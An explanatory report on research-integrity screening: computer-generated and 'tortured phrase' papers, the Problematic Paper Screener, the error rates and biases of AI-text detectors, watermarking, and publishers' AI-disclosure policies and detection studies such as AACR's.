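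Genre affects the distance between two texts most, followed by author, subject and period. Computer-science papers share a genre, so two that are unusually close probably have the same author. SCIgen's papers look like the work of a single author with a poor vocabulary. They use about 1,540 different words in every 10,000, against about 2,180 in real computer-science papers, and their sentences average 13.7 words instead of 17.3. The method repeatedly joins the two closest texts or groups of texts, which groups SCIgen's papers together, apart from papers written by people.

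Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014) reported that Labbé had found computer-generated papers in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. IEEE, the engineering society, had published more than 100 of them and Springer 16. In one, the authors wrote of "disproving that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. IEEE would not say whether its conferences were supposed to review submissions.

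Labbé had reported 85 of the papers to IEEE in 2012, and IEEE removed them without publicity. He reported another batch in December 2013, and in February 2014 both publishers said they were taking the papers down. IEEE's web pages didn't explain why the papers were missing. This is bad practice because a reader who follows a citation to an empty page can't tell whether the paper was withdrawn, moved or never existed.

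No one established who had submitted most of the papers. One named author told Nature that he first heard of the paper when the organisers contacted his university, and that he did not know why his name was on it. Another said he had been testing the conference. A man listed as a program chair told Labbé that he had never held the post. The papers were undoubtedly nonsense, but that did not prove that the people named on them had done anything wrong.

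Springer then paid for a doctoral project that produced SciDetect, which it released free of charge in March 2015. The program compares all or part of a manuscript with a collection of known fakes and reports anything closer to them than a threshold the user can adjust, according to infoDOCKET's *Springer, Université Joseph Fourier (France) Release SciDetect* (2015). Publishers could now check papers before printing them, but some fakes still got through. Six years later IOP Publishing, with Labbé advising, was retracting five computer-generated papers (Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021)).

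### The papers that stayed online

Labbé's first count was incomplete because he could not download everything behind the publishers' paywalls. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, avoided this problem by using an academic search engine that indexes full texts to look for SCIgen's stock phrases, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". They found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and estimate the rate at 75 per million papers in computing and 4.29 per million across all subjects.

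The predictive value of their search was 83.6%, so about one flag in six was wrong. But there were only 4.29 real cases per million papers, so the search wrongly flagged fewer than one paper per million. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 10,000. Searching for long, peculiar phrases can produce so few false flags because almost nobody writes them by accident.

Publishers had retracted only 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed another 34. They still offered the other 197 without a warning, sometimes for sale. In some of these papers, fraudsters had replaced SCIgen's invented bibliographies with genuine references, so that each fake inflated someone's citation count even if nobody read it.

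Screening before publication seems to have worked better where it was used. arXiv runs automated text checks on submissions, and *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reports that arXiv had wrongly accepted only one SCIgen paper.

### Counterfeit consciousness

While searching recent papers, Cabanac, Labbé and their colleague Alexander Magazinov kept finding odd wordings where readers would expect established terms. They named these wordings "tortured phrases" in *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021). A tortured phrase usually results from replacing a term word by word with synonyms.

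| Phrase in print | Established term |
|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| arbitrary timberland | random forest |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| mean square blunder | mean square error |
| bosom peril | breast cancer |

A search for 30 such phrases in May 2021 found more articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, than anywhere else. Cabanac and colleagues read several of its papers closely. One, about nursing after heart-valve surgery, included a circuit diagram from an article on water-leak detectors. Another described the delivery companies "FedEx and Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS)". It also contained a reworded summary of someone else's research, in which a convolutional neural network (CNN) had become Cable News Network. A third cited items 16 and 17 of a reference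 list that ended at 15. A fourth, which appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, had references that did not exist.

The journal had also started accepting articles oddly fast. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in the early 2021 volumes. Many of the quickly accepted articles were in special issues, which are collections on one theme, often run by guest editors.

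Publishers acted on a larger scale than they had over the SCIgen papers. In July 2021 Elsevier issued expressions of concern about six of the journal's special issues. By November it was withdrawing 165 articles in press and planning to retract 300 more from six special issues of one journal, evidently the same one. Nature's *Scammers impersonate guest editors to get sham papers published* (2021) reported that some fraudsters had posed as scientists, offered to edit special issues and filled them with sham papers. Springer Nature raised concerns about more than 400 articles that year and retracted 44 from the *Arabian Journal of Geosciences*. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature geosciences journal retracts 44 articles filled with gibberish* (2021), a group of volunteer investigators and a commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, had raised the alarm.

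### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac turned the search into a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener. Every week it looks for known phrases in about 130 million publications indexed by Dimensions, the search engine used for the earlier studies. The tortured-phrase list has grown from 276 entries in October 2021 to more than 7,000. Some entries match whenever their words occur close together, for instance within a span of five words, so they also catch variants with extra words in between.

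A single match is weak evidence. A phrase such as "enormous information" may be legitimate, and Dimensions ignores punctuation, so a match can span two sentences. The Problematic Paper Screener therefore lists an article only if it has at least five tortured phrases or one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor". Of the articles with at least one match, 3% meet this threshold, according to the site's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page, updated in June 2026.

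After the screener flags an article, a volunteer checks the phrases in context, marks the paper as problematic or genuine, and may report it on PubPeer, where the authors can reply. The publisher then decides whether to investigate. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) shows why a person has to check. It discusses tortured phrases and quotes so many that its author expected the screener to flag it and trusted the human check to clear it.

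That check takes time, and the list is public in the meantime. In *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) reported that the screener's detectors had produced 2,088 suspects as of October 2021. Users had confirmed 744 of them, and 1,344 were still unassessed. An innocent author's paper could therefore be listed as suspect for months before anyone looked at it. A notice marking each unassessed entry helps, but keeping entries private until someone has looked at the paper would be fairer.

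Nobody has published a firm error rate for the tortured-phrase search. The closest evidence is a comparison by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. They wrote a second program that looks for the same phrases directly in the text of articles, and ran it on journals from the publisher Hindawi. The two programs agreed on only 58% of the 3,371 articles that either flagged. In the first 200 results, 48 were false positives caused by faults in the database's indexing and the screener's queries, and 52 were cases that the new program had missed. Because these were the top 200 results and not a random sample, 48 in 200 is not a general error rate. Mistakes are easy to check, because anyone can open the article and look for the phrase.

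The newest totals, from early 2025, appear in *Problematic Paper Screener*, an article for The Conversation by Cabanac, Labbé and Joelving. The article reports nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each and more than 280 SCIgen papers, and says the screener contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. These retractions corrected the research record and outnumber the 46 that followed the Déjà vu survey of copied papers, but they are few compared with the number of papers flagged.

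Publishers have since moved the check to when manuscripts are submitted. The screener searches only published work, but its operators share the phrase list for free so that journals can check manuscripts against it. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, IEEE and eight other publishers among its users, along with the STM Integrity Hub. Most of them used it for years before saying so publicly.

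### Did plagiarism software cause the damage?

Critics of text matching can point to tortured phrases as a harm it created. They can argue that if journals reject copied wording, copiers will run the text through a synonym program, and readers will get gibberish instead of plagiarism. Cabanac and colleagues, who found the phrases, hold a version of this view and write that the phrases typically come from "using paraphrasing tools to evade plagiarism-detection software".

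Part of this is well documented. Cabanac and colleagues showed that rewriting software produces tortured phrases by feeding standard terms to a free rewriting website and getting the tortured versions back. They also found disguised copying in one paper, whose related-work section repeated the content of the abstracts of two papers it cited, sentence after sentence, with the words swapped.

It is an inference that authors reworded copied text to evade detection software. In 2021 the same researchers also considered careless machine translation and text generators, and said only that they believed some authors had padded manuscripts with rewritten text. They suspected paper mills were involved because the papers shared section headings, similar diagrams and a common set of colours. Evasion is still the most likely explanation for much of the rewording, because someone who isn't worried about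 software checks has little reason to make a clear sentence worse when copying it. Some authors on arXiv also kept revising their papers until the note about overlapping text disappeared.

It is much harder to show that text matching caused the damage as a whole. Journals had used it since 2008, and the rewriting website was online by 2011. The incentive to reword had therefore existed for about a decade before the screener's flags in Hindawi's journals peaked in 2020–2022. The flags in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* coincided with a sudden rush of quick acceptances. The more recent change seems to be that large numbers of papers began to reach print with almost no editorial scrutiny.

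SCIgen was not designed to evade plagiarism software, yet the papers it generated were accepted by conferences that were supposed to review them. A reviewer who read one page of a SCIgen paper or a disguised copy would have stopped it. Cabanac and colleagues make the same point about initial editorial screening, and blame the pressure on researchers to publish for the supply of such papers. Plagiarism software probably made some copied text worse, but editors who relied on a low similarity score without reading the paper let it into print.

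### Why the evidence was good, and why it is fading

A reader can judge the phrase "counterfeit consciousness" without statistics. An editor can quote it to the authors, who can reply that it is a real term in their subfield or that they were quoting someone. The publisher can print the phrase in the retraction notice, where anyone can check the reasoning.

Cabanac and colleagues also tried an early AI-text detector, built to recognise the output of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It gave a score of at least 0.9 to 81% of the abstracts that *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had accepted in under 30 days, against 3% of Elsevier's abstracts in general. The scores were useful as a sign that something was wrong at the journal, but they were unreliable for single papers. None of 50 abstracts from well-regarded mathematics journals scored that high, but 20% of them did after Google Translate had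 turned them into Chinese and back. A passage about football robots with "dark coherent regulators", apparently fuzzy logic controllers, scored only 1.5%, though any engineer would have seen that something was wrong with it.

A glaringly odd phrase shows that something has mangled the text and that nobody read it carefully, but the paper's data could still be real, so an editor has to ask to see the data.

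The larger problem is that the phrases are a by-product of crude software. An LLM asked to reword a paragraph about artificial intelligence will normally keep that term and produce text that reads well. The screener now also searches for chatbot output that authors forgot to delete, but this catches only careless people. In 2021 Cabanac and colleagues feared that any screening would start an arms race, and fluent text gives a large advantage to people trying to evade it.

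Investigators have begun to look for evidence outside the manuscript. Anna Abalkina and three colleagues collected more than 4,000 advertisements for papers, many offering places on the author list, from over 200 social media channels and matched them to published work. They identified 1,720 papers in 286 lower-prestige IEEE conference proceedings, including nearly a quarter of the papers at the worst-affected conference (For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026)). This method works just as well on papers in perfect English, provided the seller advertised them where the investigators could see.

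## AI-text detectors and authors wrongly accused

An LLM that rewords a copied paragraph, or writes a new one, normally leaves no tortured phrases. AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns in prose that seems ordinary. The first detectors often labeled human writing as AI-generated, especially when the writer was using a second language. The best current ones hardly ever flag prose written without AI, but they frequently flag human-written prose that an LLM has edited, even though many journals allow such editing.

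### Predictable words

An LLM writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and usually choosing one of the likelier ones. Early detectors ran a language model over a finished text and recorded the probability the model gave each word. They classified text made up mostly of likely words as machine-written.

The standard measure is perplexity. If the words of a text have the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, each calculated from the words before it, then

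perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

A perplexity of 10 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Take two sentences that both begin with "The", with invented probabilities for the four words that follow:

| | 1st word | 2nd word | 3rd word | 4th word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
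| Plain | exam (1/100) | was (1/4) | very (1/10) | hard (1/4) | 11 |
| Unusual | exam (1/100) | was (1/4) | cheerfully (1/20,000) | brutal (1/500) | 250 |

The plain sentence's probabilities multiply to 1 in 16,000, and the fourth root of 16,000 is about 11. For the unusual sentence, they multiply to 1 in 4 billion, which gives about 250. A detector that treats anything under 50 as AI would flag the plain sentence, although it is what most people would write about a hard exam. People with a limited English vocabulary write many sentences like it. University of Kentucky CELT warns that people describing a standard method do too.

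Perplexity also gives wrong results for famous texts. The Declaration of Independence looks machine-written because language models have processed it many times in training, so each next word is easy to predict. GPTZero adds a second measure, burstiness, or how much predictability varies across a text. People tend to mix predictable and surprising sentences more than LLMs do.

### Training on matched pairs

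Pangram, the detector that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used when it rejected papers in 2026, is a neural network trained on examples of human and machine text, and it doesn't calculate perplexity. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) report that, to build it, their company collected about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, including 3 million scientific papers. For each human text in the training set, an LLM wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. To mirror a two-star review of a restaurant, for example, the LLM wrote another two-star review of the same restaurant. Because the topic and length matched, the network had to learn to tell the texts apart by their wording.

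Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping, since most were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the half-trained detector over the rest of their human collection and picked out texts it had wrongly labelled as AI. They had LLMs write mirrors of these texts, added both to the training set, and trained the detector again. They report that the false positive rate on human texts kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 1.54% to 0.04% for scientific papers.

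These are the developer's own figures, and other developers' early claims did not last. OpenAI launched a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If one text in ten had been AI-written, about three in four of its flags would have been wrong. The same review reports that Turnitin first claimed a false positive rate of 1%, then said the rate could be up to four times higher. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?* gives 4% as Turnitin's rate for single sentences, so Turnitin's earlier and later rates may not refer to the same unit of text.

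### The exam essays of 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from this early period. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays (19.8%), and at least one flagged 89 (97.8%).

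The two sets differ in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues also tested whether vocabulary was the cause. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%, so the essays were much more likely to pass as human after an AI had edited them. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the flag rate rose from 5% to 57%. This result is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have correctly flagged some of the essays for ChatGPT's wording.

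Researchers' prose shows a similar but smaller difference. Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review ratings. We cannot tell from this how many of those authors a detector would have flagged.

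The 2023 study still shapes the debate, though it was small and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. A 2026 review of medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. An editor cannot assume that this median applies to a particular detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) paired 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with versions edited by native speakers. Across 13 detectors, false positive rates on human-written text ranged from 0% to 100%. The edits raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. Jeong works for an editing company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but that interest does not easily explain such a wide spread.

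### Error rates on unaided writing

Independent tests since 2025 mostly confirm that the leading commercial detectors rarely flag text written without AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them and an older open-source program on 1,992 human passages (news stories, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés) and on AI imitations of each. Pangram's false positive rate stayed below 1% in every genre, while the open-source program wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages.

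These results slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts they tested. For Pangram, the threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novel excerpts. A journal can't tune a detector this way, because it doesn't know which submissions are AI-written. The test also included no scholarly prose.

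Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested detectors on 72 journal abstracts, half by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and half by authors elsewhere. The research organisation Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of detectors on 495 passages, a third of them scientific. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) includes a larger test of the detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts. Two studies of online content, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), also checked their detectors on older human-written text.

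| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 everyday passages | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | Originality.ai 0–2.2% |
| Pratama | 72 abstracts | – | 0% | ZeroGPT 17%, DetectGPT 32% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | – |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | Originality.ai 4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0% | 0% | – |
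| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | – | – |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | – | – |

Finding no errors in 165 scientific passages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true error rate could still be nearly 2%. The test on 5,000 abstracts is much more informative. With only one error, it puts the true rate below about 0.11%. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still relies on perplexity and burstiness. Given GPTZero's results, the early failures don't mean that every detector using those measures is unreliable.

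The tests may understate Pangram's error rate because they use old published writing, and its developers also took training examples from old published writing, including scientific papers. If some of the test abstracts were among those examples, the extra rounds of training could have removed errors on them. The effect is probably small, because Emi and Spero found a similarly low rate on papers they had kept out of training, but that figure comes from the company.

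The evidence on non-native researchers is encouraging but limited. GPTZero flagged none of Pratama's 36 abstracts from outside the English-speaking countries, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent. The two weaker detectors showed no consistent bias. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged more of the abstracts from English-speaking countries, and DetectGPT wrongly flagged more of the others. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. These are again the developer's figures, and students' essays differ from journal articles.

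The low false positive rates come with many false negatives. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that Pangram labelled 26.5% of LLM-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human. The rate also depended strongly on which LLM version rewrote the abstract. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every scientific passage that an LLM wrote from a simple prompt, but missed a quarter when the LLM had five samples of a scientist's prose to imitate.

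Studies have reached different results on whether detectors can catch AI text reworded by "humanisers", programs designed to evade them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood one called StealthGPT. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported that Pangram and GPTZero both missed more than 96% of AI-rewritten abstracts processed by another, Undetectable AI. The studies used different humanisers, detector versions and kinds of text, so they may both be right. An editor can't know which humaniser an author used, if any, so a clean result from a detector is weak evidence that the author wrote the text without AI.

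### Human drafts that an LLM has edited

A researcher who drafts a paper and asks an LLM to correct the English has usually done nothing wrong. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, measured how scores change with this kind of help. They took 30 introductions from medical-simulation articles that predate ChatGPT and had GPT-4o produce four further versions of each. The free detector ZeroGPT gave these average scores for the share of AI text:

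| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| LLM asked to check spelling and punctuation | 20% |
| LLM asked to edit grammar, structure and readability | 43% |
| LLM wrote the text from the authors' points | 90% |
| LLM wrote the text from the title alone | 92.5% |

The detector barely distinguished between the last two versions, although one contains the authors' ideas and the other contains only what an LLM could guess from a title. Grammarly's detector gave the fully invented text a lower average score than the text based on the authors' points.

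Pratama also had LLMs improve the clarity of his 72 abstracts. GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but it rated 18% of the edited versions as 100% AI. The rate was 11% for authors in English-speaking countries and 25% for authors elsewhere, so bias reappeared after LLM editing. This may be because an LLM changes more when the original English is weaker. The choice of LLM mattered even more: GPTZero rated 28% of abstracts edited by Gemini as 100% AI, compared with 8% of those edited by ChatGPT.

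Pratama classed authors by where they worked. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise Wang and colleagues for using this method, because many researchers in the United States grew up speaking other languages. Wang and colleagues' overall result was similar to Pratama's. Detectors classed at least 97% of the original letters to journals as human, but flagged 75–85% after ChatGPT had polished them.

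*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that Gemini had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. The study calls this refinement honest editing, which is too generous. The researchers asked Gemini for a rewrite that would sound more human and required at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. But the study does show that changing the threshold won't solve the problem. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, raising the cut-off score from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of refined abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

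Some detectors now try to recognise AI editing. Pangram, for example, separately labels text that is AI-assisted but not fully AI-generated. This should spare some authors the most serious accusation, but a conference still can't tell from the label whether the help broke its rules.

### Two accusations

In November 2023 the ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich received a review of about 150 words in which the reviewer called her paper "obviously ChatGPT". No detector was involved. The editor passed the comment on, adding that he didn't know whether it was true but found the writing style unusual. Wolkovich wrote in a *Nature* column, reprinted by Dementia Researcher, that she had not used ChatGPT for any part of the paper.

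She had better evidence than most authors could offer. She writes in plain-text files and tracks them with Git, which saves each version with a dated note. Her notes included "finally writing!" and "Another 25 mins of writing progress!". Within two days she had collected them in a file, but then realised she would be spending her time trying to prove she wasn't a chatbot, which seemed to her a bad outcome. Her longer account, *I’ve been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), describes what happened when she complained. The journal allowed authors to use ChatGPT if they declared it, and a senior editor suggested changes that would make her sound less like it. One phrase he questioned was "the tyranny of terroir", which is so unlikely that a perplexity detector would probably have counted it in her favour.

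David Mingay, a visiting lecturer in the Maldives, describes in *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?* (2026) how he submitted a paper on life-skills teaching, written with a colleague, Aishath Nasheeda. At the editor's request, he added a statement that they had used no AI. The editor replied that a detection program had classified the paper as mostly AI-written, and referred to it by the title of an unrelated study about chatbots. Mingay asked whether the editor had the right paper. The editor insisted that he did and told Mingay and Nasheeda to rewrite it.

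The program's report cited high fluency, little variation in sentence length and predictable words. Mingay could offer only his statement, an account of his strict Scottish schooling, and an answer from ChatGPT that the paper was too "messy" to be AI-written. That answer was worthless as evidence because chatbots have no known error rate on such questions, but the editor had given him no better evidence to respond to. When Mingay pointed out the contradiction, the editor rejected the paper.

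Only Mingay's account is public, and he does not name the journal or the program. If the editor did check the wrong file, even a perfect detector would have led to the same false accusation. The editor could have found out in a minute by opening the file, and then asked the authors for their drafts.

### What a low error rate leaves unsolved

Defenders of detectors can fairly say that critics rely too much on results from 2023. On prose written without AI help, the best detectors are now far more accurate than people. Cheng and colleagues asked five experts to judge introductions. Of the 30 that were fully human, the experts classed 13 as AI-written, 12 as mixed and only five as human. A good detector would probably have cleared Wolkovich, whose accuser was a person relying on instinct. An editor who bans detectors but lets reviewers guess whether text is AI-written may see more false accusations.

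But the improvement helps authors only if editors use a good program, and many free ones still perform badly. Even an excellent program with a false positive rate of 0.02% would wrongly flag about 40 papers a month if journals used it to screen 200,000 human-written ones. Editors could manage to investigate that many, provided they had some way to tell which flags were wrong.

Even with lower error rates, an editor has no source document to compare with the flagged text. Detectors that list their reasons help only a little more. Mingay could not refute "low variance in sentence length", and he could have increased the variance only by writing worse. Emi and Spero themselves strongly discourage using Pangram as the sole basis for judging academic integrity.

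The author therefore has to supply the evidence. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends looking at drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's explanation. These are sensible things to ask for, and an author who can explain every choice in a paper gives stronger evidence than any detector score. But many honest authors keep no detailed history, and a dishonest one could create a false history by typing in a chatbot's text a paragraph at a time. Wolkovich now records all her writing in Git from the first day, but says that even this isn't conclusive proof.

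Greater accuracy also doesn't help a detector tell drafting from permitted editing or translation, because even a perfect detector would identify only which sentences an LLM had worded. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions set a strict limit on false positives, partly so that permitted editing will pass. But changing the threshold had little effect on refined abstracts, which suggests that a strict limit won't protect authors whose text an LLM has substantially reworded. Those authors would still depend on an editor who asks what the LLM did before deciding anything.

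### Watermarks

Developers could make detection more reliable by having their LLMs mark text as it is generated. In the method that Emi and Spero describe, a secret rule labels some words "green", and the LLM chooses those words more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words to check for the mark.

Suppose half of all words are green at each step. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones. An LLM that picks green words 70% of the time will use about 140. If a person's choices are independent of the rule, the chance of reaching 140 by accident is less than one in 100 million. The false positive rate can therefore be calculated without testing a sample of old abstracts. Plain English should be no more likely to be wrongly flagged than ornate English, since the rule does not depend on how predictable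 a word is.

Google announced in 2024 that it was watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot. But according to Bloomberg Businessweek, OpenAI held back a tool for detecting AI writing, partly because it might harm people who write English as a second language. In 2024, Emi and Spero judged watermarks impractical because anyone could already download LLMs that don't add them, and because a second LLM could remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

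A watermark would show only that a particular company's LLM had chosen the words. If a researcher wrote a whole paper in Portuguese and had that LLM translate it, the translation would have the watermark on every page, just like a paper the LLM had invented.

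## AI-text screening at the American Association for Cancer Research and other publishers

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), a scientific society that publishes journals, has run an AI-text detector on four years of submissions. The results show unusually clearly how much text worded by LLMs a publisher receives and how much of it authors declare.

### Four years of cancer manuscripts

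In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale studied manuscripts and reviews that ten AACR journals received from 2021 through 2024. They presented the results in September 2025 at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on journal publishing. They used a detector to score how likely 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviews were to contain AI-generated text. They estimated the detector's false positive rate from texts submitted before October 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist.

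| | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.22% (40 of 18,467) | 23% (2,749 of 11,959) |
| Methods sections | 0.07% (13 of 18,303) | 10% (1,209 of 11,875) |
| Reviews | 0.03% (4 of 12,908) | 4.8% (348 of 7,211) |

Evanko and Di Natale chose methods sections partly because they had seen detectors make mistakes on them, but this detector made fewer mistakes on methods sections than on abstracts. In 2024, the share of flagged abstracts ranged from 12–15% at three of the journals to 28–33% at two others. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to use an LLM.

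AACR required authors to disclose LLM use. In *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*, an account of the conference, Alves (2025) reports that fewer than 25% did so, evidently counting only authors whose text the detector had flagged. Alves adds that many in the audience doubted the detector's accuracy. The results for texts from before ChatGPT answer most of the doubt about false positives. They don't show how authors used an LLM, though, and Evanko and Di Natale say they could not tell generated text from translated or edited text. The 23% therefore includes abstracts that researchers wrote themselves and asked an LLM to tidy.

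Before peer review, editors rejected manuscripts with flagged text much more often than others, wherever the authors worked. Alves reads this as institutional bias against AI use. But a colleague put the texts through the detector for the study, so the editors probably never saw the scores. They may have recognised a chatbot's style and disliked it, or the manuscripts may have been weaker.

### An error that can be subtracted

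At the false positive rate measured before ChatGPT, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 20 abstracts in 2024. Subtracting these from the 2,749 flagged abstracts lowers the estimated share with LLM text from 23.0% to 22.8%. If the real false positive rate were ten times higher, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 200 abstracts, and the corrected share would still be more than a fifth of AACR's abstracts (21.3%).

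The difference between 20 and 200 wrong flags matters a great deal to authors. The average error rate can be used to calculate how many flags are wrong, but not which ones, so it can't be used to correct any individual flag. An editor who wrote to all 2,749 groups of authors would be contacting 20 or 200 innocent ones among them.

These figures also assume that the detector missed nothing. If it flags a share *q* of all texts, with false positive rate *f* and sensitivity *s*, then

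true share = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If sensitivity were 80%, AACR's 23% would mean that about 28.5% of abstracts contained LLM text. This correction, too, works only for the whole group, since it adds several hundred abstracts to the total without identifying them for an editor.

Trends can mislead if the error rates change. Detectors miss text from some LLMs more often than from others, so the flagged share could fall after authors switch to a new model, even if just as many use LLMs. Researchers who read a lot of LLM prose may also start to write like it, which would raise the false positive rate above its 2022 level. Even so, a publisher that wants to know whether LLM use is growing can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a case against one author.

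### Who decides at AACR

In the last quarter of 2023, AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI, and the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but by their counts it is 26%, and with numbers this small it could be chance. Flagged reviews then rose to an average of 87 a quarter in 2024 (348 in total), nearly twice the number before the ban, so any effect was brief.

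Reviewers are banned from using LLMs at all, so a correct flag on a review very probably means the reviewer broke the rule. But authors may use an LLM if they declare it, so an editor with a flagged manuscript first has to look for a declaration.

AACR enforces its policy through a submission checklist and editorial review, according to an April 2026 summary by BioRender, a company whose website tracks publishers' AI rules. By that account, editors decide what happens to authors and reviewers, and a detector's score has no fixed consequence.

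AACR has a clearer rule for abstracts submitted to its meetings. Authors may use AI to revise or translate text they wrote themselves (Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, 2026). If AI produces new text, they must say so in a sentence at the end of the abstract (AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines*, 2025). The distinction is sensible, but AACR's own study could not tell the two uses apart, so an editor would have to ask the authors.

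### Disclosure rules without detection

Other publishers have counted how often authors declare using AI. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) then examined manuscripts sent to 49 of its journals. According to Alves, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions, although surveys have found that 50–76% of researchers use AI in their work. The JAMA Network also asks every author. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

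The gap between the AI use researchers report in surveys and the use they declare with manuscripts overstates how much they conceal. A researcher who uses a chatbot to write code will answer yes in a survey but may have nothing to declare about the next manuscript. In a survey reported in Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use, and the publisher rewrote its guidelines in response. Others may know the rule but fear the consequences of following it, and AACR's figures on early rejection won't reassure them.

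He and Bu (2025) conducted the largest study of disclosure rules, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated how much LLM text appeared in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned AI outright. LLM text increased at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

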